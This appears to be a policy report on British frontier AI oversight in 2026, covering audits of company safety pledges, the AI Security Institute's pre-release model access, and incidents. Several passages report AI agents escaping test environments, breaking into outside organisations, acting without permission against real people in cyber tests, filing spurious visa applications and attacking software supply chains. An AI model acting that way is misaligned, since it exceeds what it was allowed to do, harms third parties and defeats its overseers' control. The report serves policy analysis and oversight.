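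The risk of retaliation gives Britain a reason to act with other countries, as Byrne proposes. Cutting off Britain alone would cost American companies much less than cutting off the EU and several other large markets as well. Reynolds's alternative is a "sovereign capability", a domestic AI industry that would make Britain less dependent on foreign models. Building one would take years, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that British industrial electricity costs three times as much as American, a serious handicap for training large models in Britain.

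## Audits of company pledges: how voluntary commitments held up

Without a frontier AI law, Britain relied on promises that developers made at summits in Bletchley Park in November 2023 and Seoul in May 2024. Researchers have since checked how well companies keep such promises. The largest American developers did much of what they had promised. But several smaller signatories never published the main document they had promised, and four of the largest companies later weakened their most demanding commitment.

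### What the companies promised

Ten countries and the European Union joined the Bletchley understanding on testing, along with Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google and its subsidiary Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), they recognised that it was important to work together on testing the next generation of models, and that risks need rigorous assessment before and after release. The statement named no particular tests, set no deadline and did not oblige any company to hand over a model. In a press release, the UK government nevertheless described the understanding as a move away from leaving responsibility for safety "solely with the companies".

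The governments mainly took on a role in testing models "developed within their countries", and planned to share the results with countries where those models would be used. Few frontier models come from Britain, so ministers would often have had to wait for test results from Washington. AISI avoided this by getting access directly from the companies, with their consent.

The Seoul commitments were more specific. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in an archive of AI policy documents, lists the 16 original signatories and eight numbered promises. Each company promised to set risk thresholds, explain how it chose them, and plan what to do if a model reached one. It would also publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. If a company could not keep the risk below its threshold, it promised "not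 to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

The companies promised much less on outside scrutiny. They would consider the results of external evaluations "as appropriate", a phrase that appears four times in the eight promises, and would explain "how, if at all" outsiders took part in assessing risks. They would also share some confidential details with trusted bodies such as their "home governments", meaning the government of the country where each company has its headquarters. None of the 16 companies has its headquarters in the UK, so a company could keep this promise without telling the UK government anything in confidence, even though the UK had announced the commitments jointly with South Korea.

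### How the companies scored

Three audits cover most of the important developers. The earliest concerns eight promises that companies made to the White House in 2023, which the Seoul signatories repeated almost unchanged in a single paragraph. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on what each had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every indicator separately, agreed on 76% of them, and settled the rest with their co-authors. The average company met 53% of the indicators, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

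SaferAI, a non-profit that studies risk management, scored 12 safety frameworks from AI companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). The median score was 18%.

The most recent audit is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. They relied on public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. The last column below uses the American grade-point scale, where an A is worth 4.0.

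| Company | Wang and colleagues: White House pledges met | Stelling and colleagues: framework score | Future of Life Institute: overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C (2.28) |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ (2.66) |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C (2.01) |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ (1.32) |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | Not graded |
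| Cohere | 43% | 8% | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F (0.65) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | Did not sign | No framework | D- (0.88) |
| Mistral | Did not sign | No framework | F (0.33) |

The first two columns differ so much because they measure different things. Wang and colleagues asked whether a company had done roughly what it promised, and they were lenient. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Stelling and colleagues asked whether a framework would satisfy an experienced risk manager in a dangerous industry, which is far more than anyone promised in Seoul. Anthropic's 34% is a score against that standard, not the share of its promises that it kept.

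A fairer standard for the frameworks is existing practice at other AI companies. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so most companies could improve a great deal by adopting methods already in use.

The companies also did badly on independent checks of their work. None of the 12 frameworks contained a promise to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference, and seven scored zero on internal audit. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay some of their outside testers. OpenAI also disclosed that external testing finished only after its own staff had been using the model widely. James Drayson, who runs the London AI company Locai Labs, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the field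 was "the Wild West", with each developer deciding for itself which tests to run before release.

The scores deserve some caution. The institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several researchers on its panel share that concern. The institute also borrowed SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its section on frameworks, so the two audits are not fully independent. SaferAI had helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third with 24%. Meta ranks just above Google in one audit and well below it in the other, which suggests that the middle rankings depend on the method. But Anthropic and OpenAI take the top two places in all three audits.

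A bigger weakness is that all three audits depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. A low score can mean poor safety work or good work that the company does not disclose. The institute says it has to assume that official company reports are truthful. In 2023 the White House set up no way to check whether companies kept their promises, and the researchers who later tried to check could not require companies to provide evidence.

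### Missing frameworks and dropped thresholds

The promise to publish a framework is the easiest to check, because it had a deadline. By the end of 2025, ten of the 16 original Seoul signatories had published one that SaferAI could score. IBM and Samsung had issued similar documents, according to METR (2025), a research group that evaluates AI models. The other four (Inflection AI, Mistral, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi) had published nothing. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Among these, Magic and Nvidia published frameworks, but the Chinese companies 01.AI and MiniMax did not.

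Mistral and Z.ai still had no public framework in June 2026, 16 months after the deadline. Mistral told Axios that the institute's approach penalises open models. It said customers can download its models and add the safety controls they need, and outsiders can examine the models. This is a reasonable objection to some of the grades, but it doesn't explain why Mistral failed to publish a document it had promised. Mistral has also signed the EU's Code of Practice, under which companies supply a framework to the AI Office, so the office may have one that the public can't read. Z.ai answered the institute's survey, and the institute says Z.ai defers entirely to government guidance on the gravest risks.

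xAI's case is more troubling because it makes some of the largest models. Stelling and colleagues report that the company had promised in its framework to share evaluation results, but released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, where developers usually publish them. At the time, xAI had only a draft framework, although the Seoul deadline had passed five months earlier. The draft set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and Grok 4's results on cyber tests exceeded them. xAI removed the thresholds from the final version, which it published in August.

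A company may revise a draft, and xAI may have had technical reasons for thinking the thresholds were badly chosen. It did not return the institute's 2026 survey, where it could have explained the change. But a threshold is of little use if the company can remove it after a model has crossed it. The institute's reviewers also found no procedure at xAI linking a crossed threshold to a release decision.

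### The retreat from pausing

Most seriously, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to danger thresholds, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic had committed to pausing unilaterally, but in the February 2026 version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, it promised only to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors were doing. One reviewer thought this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements if a competitor behaves differently.

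The companies say that stopping alone would achieve little. Shortly before the index appeared, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. But they would do so only if several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify.

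This is a serious argument, since a careful company that pauses may let a careless one overtake it. However, the Seoul promise had no exception for competitors. The signatories said their approaches might evolve, but promised to explain any changes publicly, with reasons. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened without clear justification, and that outsiders couldn't easily distinguish a sensible revision from a retreat. Where companies gave no clear justification, they appear to have broken the promise to explain as well.

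The companies' answer also shows the limit of voluntary pledges. If a company will pause only when its rivals do, individual promises can't solve the problem. Solving it would take a law or an agreement that binds the rivals too.

### From unenforceable to ineffective?

The pledges appear to have had some effect even though nobody could enforce them. In March 2025, a month after the Seoul deadline, METR examined nine safety policies that companies had published since its previous analysis. No law required these policies at the time. Companies would probably have written some of them anyway, but the appearance of so many at once suggests that the deadline had an effect. The policies then became the basis for legal duties in the EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53, which would have been harder to write without working examples.

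Voluntary testing also produced results. In June, the technology minister Baroness Lloyd told the House of Lords that AISI had tested more than 30 models, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had strengthened their safeguards because of its findings (Hansard, 2026). In the same debate, the Conservative peer Lord Young argued that Anthropic's decision to send Mythos to AISI proved that companies have a commercial incentive to take safety seriously. Labour's Lord Watson disagreed. He said Anthropic had chosen not to release Mythos to the public, but a more profit-driven company might choose differently. By September, Anthropic had reportedly not offered AISI the newer Mythos 5.1, which weakened Young's example.

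Public embarrassment can also push a company to be more open, at least for a while. After unauthorised changes to Grok's instructions led the chatbot to censor political content and later to make racially charged statements, xAI published the instructions in 2025 and promised to keep them up to date. When the Future of Life Institute checked in mid-2026, xAI had last updated them the previous December.

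It is harder to say how much of this good behaviour the pledges caused. All 16 companies in the White House audit published what their models could do, but they would do that anyway to attract customers. Companies that signed first met 69% of the indicators on average, compared with 45% for those that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the pledges partly described what responsible companies were already doing and had less effect on the rest.

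The companies have mostly kept the easy promises, such as publishing a policy or joining a forum. They did badly on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on this, and the average was 17%, although some may have withheld details for security reasons. The promise to stop is the most demanding, and the leading companies began to withdraw from it as their models were becoming capable enough for it to matter.

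### What a British law would have added

If Parliament had simply made the Seoul text binding, as newspapers expected in 2024, the effects would have been uneven.

A duty to publish a framework by a fixed date would have been easy to enforce in court. But it would not have made the public much safer, because most of the companies that missed the deadline are not at the frontier and several do little business in Britain. A duty to publish test results would have been more useful. It would have applied to Grok 4, which people in Britain could use, and a regulator could have fined xAI for releasing the model without publishing its test results.

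Outside testing would hardly have changed, because the companies had promised only to consider it and to explain whether they used it. A lawyer could defend almost any decision as "appropriate". The clause on home governments would have needed rewriting before AISI could receive anything under it. A company that sets its own thresholds can avoid the duty to stop by raising them, as xAI's removal of its draft thresholds suggests.

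A British law could have enforced part of the companies' promise to stop by forbidding them to offer a dangerous model in Britain, but it couldn't easily have stopped them from developing the model in California. It could have applied the same rule to every competitor selling in Britain, which would have partly answered the companies' complaint about acting alone.

The most useful addition would have been a power to demand evidence. It would have let a regulator find out, as the auditors could not, whether a company with a weak framework had good safeguards that it kept private, or whether one with an impressive framework was ignoring it. The United States has begun to deal with the lack of independent checks by other means. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to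 hire external safety auditors.

Opponents of a law can reply that companies would do only what it required. The framework that Anthropic published in December 2025 to comply with SB 53 is some evidence for this. It was less comprehensive than the company's older voluntary policy, which is why Stelling and colleagues scored the older policy instead. SB 53 also fines companies for breaking their frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise less. Anthropic made its pause pledge conditional only two months after publishing its framework.

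The timing proves little, however. SB 53's fines are trivial for a company of Anthropic's size, and the institute's reviewers blamed competition for the retreat. The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. Legal duties therefore seem to have made the documents more complete while competition weakened the promises in them.

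A legal minimum would matter most for the companies that now do least. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, met 74% of the White House indicators on average, while the other ten companies met 41%. A minimum set between those figures would have required real work from the other ten companies and little from the Forum's members.

Parliament could also reduce companies' temptation to promise less by setting the minimum that every framework must contain, fining companies that fall short of it, and leaving any further promises voluntary. It could then require a company that loosened its framework to publish its reasons within a few days. Every Seoul signatory had already agreed to publish such reasons in some form.

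## Case study: the AI Security Institute's access to unreleased models

AISI sees more than auditors of company pledges could, because developers let its staff use their models directly, sometimes before release and with safeguards switched off. The largest developers agreed to this for most of three years, which gave ministers their best argument that Britain could manage without a statutory power. Then in September 2026 Anthropic launched a model that AISI had not tested, and it emerged that the White House had been asking companies to hold such models back.

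### What consent achieved

The AI Security Institute (AISI) says it began testing models before release in the winter of 2023–24. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A year later, AISI examined a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 for misalignment, meaning a tendency to act against the intentions of its users or developers. In May 2026, according to Westminster Brief's transcript, Narayan told MPs that AISI was "one of the only labs in the world" to have worked with all the frontier companies before deployment.

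Some of this access went much further than a customer's. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reports that by September 2025 Anthropic had given government researchers models from several stages of development, configurations it never made public, and internal security information. The researchers looked for ways round early safeguards and used data from classifiers, the programs that screen a model's requests and replies. Anthropic changed its defences in response to their findings. If outside testers find a weakness only after launch, someone else may have found it first.

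AISI's best-known results concern hacking. It builds "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that a model must break into without human help, and has had to keep building harder ones.

| Published | Model | Range | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Newer version of Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Newer version of Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
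| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The April test was the first in which any model finished the 32-step attack, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that a month later a newer version doubled the April success rate and solved a second range that no earlier model had solved.

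Zero Energy was a different kind of test because its designers put the simulated company network through a security review and planted no way in. The model had to find an unintended weakness (AI Security Institute, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). The fastest attempt took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026). But no security team was defending the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. AISI also tested the model with its cyber safeguards disabled, so the public version would probably do much worse. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyber security, still told organisations to reassess their resilience in response to the result (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

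The disabled safeguards make the test weaker evidence about ordinary users, but they are also why AISI's access matters. To find out what someone could do after stealing a model or getting past its safeguards, a government needs a version that customers can't buy. AISI published the Zero Energy results after OpenAI had launched GPT-6.2 Astra, so the results show that AISI had unusual access, but not that it had the model before launch.

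Testers with early access can still miss problems. Before Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, AISI, the US government and other testers spent thousands of hours attacking the models without finding a universal jailbreak, a single trick that defeats a model's safeguards on almost any request, according to Quartz (2026). Within days the US government restricted both models because it feared that users could get past the safeguards. AISI also can't block a release, whatever it finds. In the May exchange with Narayan, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds pointed out that AISI's work had not stopped xAI's Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images, and asked whether the voluntary approach needed a review.

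### The committee's warning in 2024

Shortly before the 2024 election, the House of Commons technology committee published a report on AI governance. According to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the committee welcomed AISI's progress in recruiting researchers but worried that it might struggle to get models before release without the power to compel access. The committee also asked AISI to name the models it had tested, summarise the results and say whether it had requested changes. An up-to-date list like this would make it easy to establish what AISI missed in 2026, but much of the evidence comes from unnamed officials instead.

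One of the then Conservative government's conditions for legislating was a lack of confidence that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively. The committee wanted the next government to report to Parliament every quarter on whether the conditions had been met. By autumn 2026, a minister writing such a report would have had to explain why a leading developer had not given AISI its newest model. The committee had been thinking of reluctant companies, but the US government did most to put AISI's access at risk.

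### The White House starts choosing who gets models

In June 2026 President Trump asked developers to voluntarily share new models with the US government for up to 30 days before wider release, and to work with his administration to choose "trusted partners" for early access, Scientific American reported. The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that month were mandatory and barred foreign nationals from using the models, even if they lived in the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly, so it suspended both models for everybody until the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 then returned worldwide, while Mythos 5 returned only to selected American organisations.

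Before that dispute ended, two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked a company to restrict a model before launch. One of the two offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director, later made the request about AISI. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by mid-July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the American approach volatile and said it undercut safety work elsewhere.

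AISI fared surprisingly well over the summer. It had tested Mythos 5 before the launch and, as Ticong notes, could keep testing it while Anthropic was otherwise supplying only American organisations. In July a British official could reasonably have concluded that Washington regarded AISI as a partner rather than as just another foreign user.

### September and October 2026

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI first. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that the company said the model was available only to "a set of US organisations" and that it was working with the US government to widen access. Two days later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which AISI had tested in advance. Testing Astra was arguably more important, since OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated it "Critical" for hacking ability, a level the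 company had never given a model before.

About a week after the launch, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release tests of Mythos 5.1 but had given comparable American bodies access. This was the first such exclusion, according to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The newspaper's sources in the British government feared that AI companies were turning protectionist. The Cabinet Office did not complain in public. It said that AISI still worked closely with its industry partners, "including Anthropic", and pointed to the test of GPT-6 Astra.

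On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. "Because they're American companies", the official added, and claimed that the policy covered every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day.

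AISI meanwhile kept working with what it had. On 28 September it reported that GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, attacked the software supply chain without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models had. (Such an attack tampers with code that other people's programs depend on.)

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request and that American developers could again give Britain early access (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). The next day Narayan told Parliament that the government had been working with the companies and Washington "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release, and that AISI's scientists were now evaluating the latest generation, including Gemini 4 Argon (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026).

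### Which models AISI missed

| Model | Launched | Did AISI have it before launch? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Probably not |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Probably not |

Only the first of the three gaps is well established. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model. The evidence for the models of 22 September is Kelly (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, which linked the White House request to them and counted Opus 5.5 as the second Anthropic model in a month to bypass AISI. Neither company confirmed this. Politico reported that Anthropic seemed so far to have agreed to the request, but based this on Mythos 5.1.

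It is harder to say how long AISI went without the models. The reversal of the request was reported 17 days after the request itself, but the request must have been made before it was reported, and nobody has published its date. Narayan's statement came 41 days after the launch of Mythos 5.1 but did not mention that model, so it is unclear from the statement when AISI gained access to it, or whether it did. The one model he named belongs to Google, which was not among the companies in the reported request.

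Findings about one version of a model soon stop describing the version people are using, so a 41-day wait is long. Anthropic replaced Mythos 5.1 with Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, which means a tester who waited until 12 October had missed about 60% of Mythos 5.1's time as the newest Mythos model. The two versions differ considerably. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the newer model scored 89.6% and its predecessor 78.3% on one of the company's tests, which asks a model to rediscover known software flaws.

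The loss was still smaller than it sounds. Mythos 5.1 has the same underlying model as Fable 5.1, which Anthropic put on general release the same day. AISI could study Fable 5.1 like anyone else, though with safeguards blocking the most sensitive work. Opus 5.5 and the two OpenAI models also went on general release. AISI lost the chance to influence the models before launch, and it lost access to Mythos 5.1, the version with relaxed safeguards.

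Anthropic had found severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of its simulated runs with Mythos 5 and in about 30% with Mythos 5.1, a large improvement if it is real. Anthropic warned that the test does not predict behaviour in the real world. AISI had already caught Mythos 5 misbehaving, so it was the obvious outside body to check the result before launch.

### Why access failed, and why it came back

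Anthropic has not said why AISI did not get Mythos 5.1. The White House request is the most likely reason, but if the policy covered every new frontier model, it is unclear why AISI got early access to GPT-6 Astra in the same week. Perhaps American testers had already finished with Astra, or perhaps officials applied the policy loosely and Anthropic, after its experience in June, was the more careful of the two companies.

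AISI's own testing may also have played a part. In August it disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests had acted without permission against real people and organisations (Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). Most of the unauthorised actions involved Mythos 5. Anthropic then paused some outside cyber evaluations and tightened its controls, according to Ticong. It might therefore have hesitated to give the same testers the next Mythos model, whatever Washington wanted. No one has reported that this was the reason, but the timing fits, and a legal power would not have removed such doubts.

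Diplomacy probably did most to restore access, though the White House's policy may already have been weakening. Narayan credited talks at a gathering of AI developers hosted by the King at Dumfries House in Scotland, and at the United Nations in New York, where Burnham had met Trump on 22 September. But the White House was also changing its attitude to AI safety. Two days before the Telegraph's story, Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. The request was also meant to be temporary, since it asked for American testing to come first.

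The episode shows that AISI could lose early access to a leading model within weeks of having it, through a decision in which Britain had no formal say. It also shows that British ministers could then help restore access without any legal power. One case can't establish how often this will happen, or whether ministers would succeed again with a different president or in a trade dispute. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute called the withholding "just the start of what is to come" and thought it unserious for any British AI strategy to depend on AISI for more than another two years.

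If he is right, the loss would be much greater than it was in September. AISI can always test open models, and in 2026 it found that leading ones matched the hacking ability of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. If Britain lost access to every unreleased American model, it could still test open models and the public versions of American ones with their safeguards on, but it would usually learn about a new danger after attackers had begun to explore it.

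### Would a statutory power have helped?

Whether a law would have changed what happened in September 2026 depends first on which bill Parliament would have passed. The two measures that newspapers described in September 2024 would probably have changed little, because the Seoul promises did not oblige any company to accept outside testing. Only the stronger version that Computing reported, which would have required companies to provide models to AISI, could have made a difference.

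If the stronger version had become law in 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI could have told the White House that they were legally bound to share. That would have been a better answer to a polite request than wanting to stay on good terms with British scientists. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued for compulsion when the Mythos 5.1 story broke. He wrote that an institute that waits for companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth".

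A British legal duty on companies to let AISI test models before launch would also have strengthened ministers' position in negotiations with Washington. The White House wanted to test models first, but it did not ask for AISI to be denied access. Ministers could have agreed to let the Americans go first in return for a guaranteed turn for AISI before launch. If the American review took its full 30 days and AISI's took 14, a company could satisfy both governments by starting 44 days before launch. Without a duty, ministers had to persuade Washington and each company to give AISI any access before launch.

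But the duty might not have covered the model at the centre of the dispute. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so a law about models sold in Britain would not have applied to it directly. Parliament could have avoided this by applying the duty to the underlying model, which Mythos 5.1 shares with Fable 5.1, so that the general release of Fable 5.1 would have brought both within the law. It could also have applied the duty to the company, as California partly does with its revenue test. Nobody knows whether a bill drafted in 2025 would have done either, because Anthropic had not yet begun to release one model in two versions with different safeguards.

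A request can also become an order, as happened with the export controls in June. A company under both an American ban on sharing a model and a British duty to share it would have to break one of them or stop selling the model in Britain, the loss of access that Reynolds fears. Fining the company would be slow and would not give the Institute the model. A sensible Act would excuse a company whose own government forbids it to share, but the duty would then not apply where Britain had least influence.

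A rough comparison with the EU is discouraging for supporters of compulsion. The EU could enforce its AI Act from August, yet its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after months of talks, and did not have Mythos 5.1 either. Britain had tested Mythos 5 before its launch without any such law. ENISA does not enforce the AI Act, so this is not a direct test of the Act's powers, but it suggests that in 2026 a tester's expertise and relationships mattered more than its government's legislation.

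Expertise is the main thing Britain has to offer. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the withholding a "worrying precedent" and noted that AISI has more capacity than its American counterpart. In July the two institutes had together assessed the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. American officials who shut AISI out therefore lose some of its help. A compulsory power might have changed how those officials saw the arrangement. McBride argues that a British-led network of institutes with early access to American models can already look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad, and that a statute would strengthen that impression.

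The officials who reportedly fear that AISI would lose its early access because of a new regulator have a reasonable point about how companies behave. Much of what AISI receives is hard to define in a statute. Parliament can require a company to provide a finished model, but it would struggle to require the company's engineers to explain half-built safeguards, or to make the company let outsiders attack the systems that monitor its own agents, as AISI's testers have done. A company that resented a legal duty to give access could supply only what the Act listed. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that evaluators will need more access as models become more sophisticated.

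The fear that a law would make companies cooperate less with AISI is an untested prediction. OpenAI has asked for binding British requirements, so it would be odd for the company to cooperate less once they were in place. Companies also benefit from AISI's work, since it finds weaknesses they would rather fix before launch. An Act could set a minimum, such as access to the finished model with its safeguards disabled, and leave deeper cooperation to agreement. That arrangement would be most likely to harm AISI's relations with companies that already cooperate reluctantly, where AISI has the least to lose.

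The lack of a statutory power therefore had a limited effect in the autumn of 2026. At most, it deprived the Institute of several weeks of early access to four models. A duty based on British sales would have been more useful for the three that reached the British public than for Mythos 5.1. The stronger reason for a statutory power is that the next gap in access could last longer.

### Separating the tester from the regulator

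A bill could keep AISI as a scientific body and give the legal powers to another body. The Tony Blair Institute favoured such a division in 2024, and it fits AISI's view of its job. AISI told the 2024 committee's inquiry that it would not declare any system "safe" or take responsibility for release decisions. Britain already has a similar division in aviation, where one body investigates accidents to learn from them and another regulates airlines, partly so that people will speak openly to the investigators.

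The difficulty is deciding which findings AISI should share with the regulator. If AISI had to share them all, companies would treat every test as an inspection, and separating the two bodies would have little practical effect. If it shared none, the regulator would need its own testers and would have to compete for them with AISI, which employs more than 100 of the country's specialists. The regulator could also approve a model that AISI knew to be dangerous.

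A workable compromise would let AISI keep ordinary findings between itself and the developer, and require it to report only severe dangers that the developer had failed to address by a fixed date. The regulator would have the power to demand access but use it only when a company refused to cooperate. This would not entirely remove the officials' worry, because they reportedly fear the creation of any new regulator, even one separate from AISI. But it would give companies a good reason to prefer the voluntary arrangement, since those that kept working with AISI might never hear from the regulator.

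A separate regulator could also supervise AISI. AISI holds versions of frontier models with their safeguards disabled, and its cyber tests reached real people in 2026. It has since described improvements to its security and the work that remains. If Parliament compels companies to hand over their most dangerous models, Parliament will need to set security standards for whoever receives them, and AISI should not be the only judge of whether it meets those standards.

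## Incidents and legal gaps of 2026: what the postponed bill could have changed

As far as anyone knows, AISI's lost weeks of access in the autumn harmed nobody. Critics of the postponement can cite more alarming events. During 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) escaped their developers' test environments. In late November, an attack that probably involved AI led the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays British pensions and benefits, to shut down its online services. The postponed bill would have made a difference only if its duties had covered such events and taken effect before they happened.

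### Agents that escaped from tests

In the best-known cases, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations, and agents took unauthorised actions in AISI's own cyber tests. *Clarifying Legal Protection for AI Agent Incident Reports* (Schlangen, 2026) also describes an agent that submitted 20 spurious applications for American visas in May and August while Anthropic was testing it.

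These incidents all happened during tests, so a duty to submit a finished model to outsiders before its release would usually have begun too late. OpenAI's models escaped during a safety evaluation, which is the kind of work a testing duty is supposed to encourage. More tests of dangerous abilities also create more opportunities for a model to escape. AISI's own trouble shows that government testers can make the same mistakes as companies.

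Outside testing of earlier models might have shown that they tended to exceed their instructions, and their developers could then have secured the next models' test environments more tightly. But OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies involved, were already letting AISI examine their models, so a legal duty to do so would have added little in their case.

Rules on containment would have been more useful than rules on release. In August the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued interim advice on AI agents after several incidents of this kind. The journalist Graham Turner reports that it covers human oversight, access controls, monitoring, ways to halt an agent quickly, and sandboxing (keeping the agent in a sealed-off part of a computer system). The NCSC can't make anyone follow this advice. A law could have required developers to take similar measures during training and testing,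 but the press reports of Labour's bill mentioned nothing so specific.

A duty to report incidents could also have limited the damage. If OpenAI had had to tell a British authority within a day or two, other laboratories could have checked their own test environments before OpenAI was ready to publish. Anthropic's visa applications came three months apart. If the company had noticed the earlier ones in time, reporting them promptly might have prevented the later ones.

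The government was poorly prepared for such incidents. On 12 October Narayan told Parliament that officials were still developing plans for what to do when AI agents cause serious harm. The same day, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) warned that a major incident of this kind could unfold faster and spread wider than the emergencies governments are designed to handle. Ministers could have written the response plans in 2025 without a new law, so postponing the bill doesn't explain why they weren't ready.

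### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

The attack on the DWP took place on Thursday 26 November. The department has the largest budget in the British government, about £320 billion in 2025–26 according to Khan. Martin's *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (2026) reports that the department took its online welfare and pension services down as a precaution but kept making payments. The website for universal credit, a benefit that millions of people receive, came back after six days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *DWP restores universal credit online platform six days after AI-enabled cyber-attack* (2026). Online services for pensions and a disability benefit were still down on 2 December. The department had found no evidence that the attackers took personal data.

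Ministers blame AI, but they have not published their evidence. Burnham told MPs on 30 November that the speed and nature of the activity indicated the use of AI tools, then said later in the same answer that he was "confirming" an AI-enabled attack. His office kept to the more cautious wording. Nobody has said publicly which model the attackers used, whether it acted alone or helped human hackers, or which agency made the assessment.

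Without those facts, we can say only when a testing duty would have helped. If the attackers used a leading American model through its ordinary public service, outside testers might have found the weakness in its safeguards before launch, as AISI's testers have done for OpenAI and Anthropic. But testing makes this kind of misuse harder without ruling it out. Thousands of hours of test attacks on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their launch in June did not settle the doubts about those models' safeguards.

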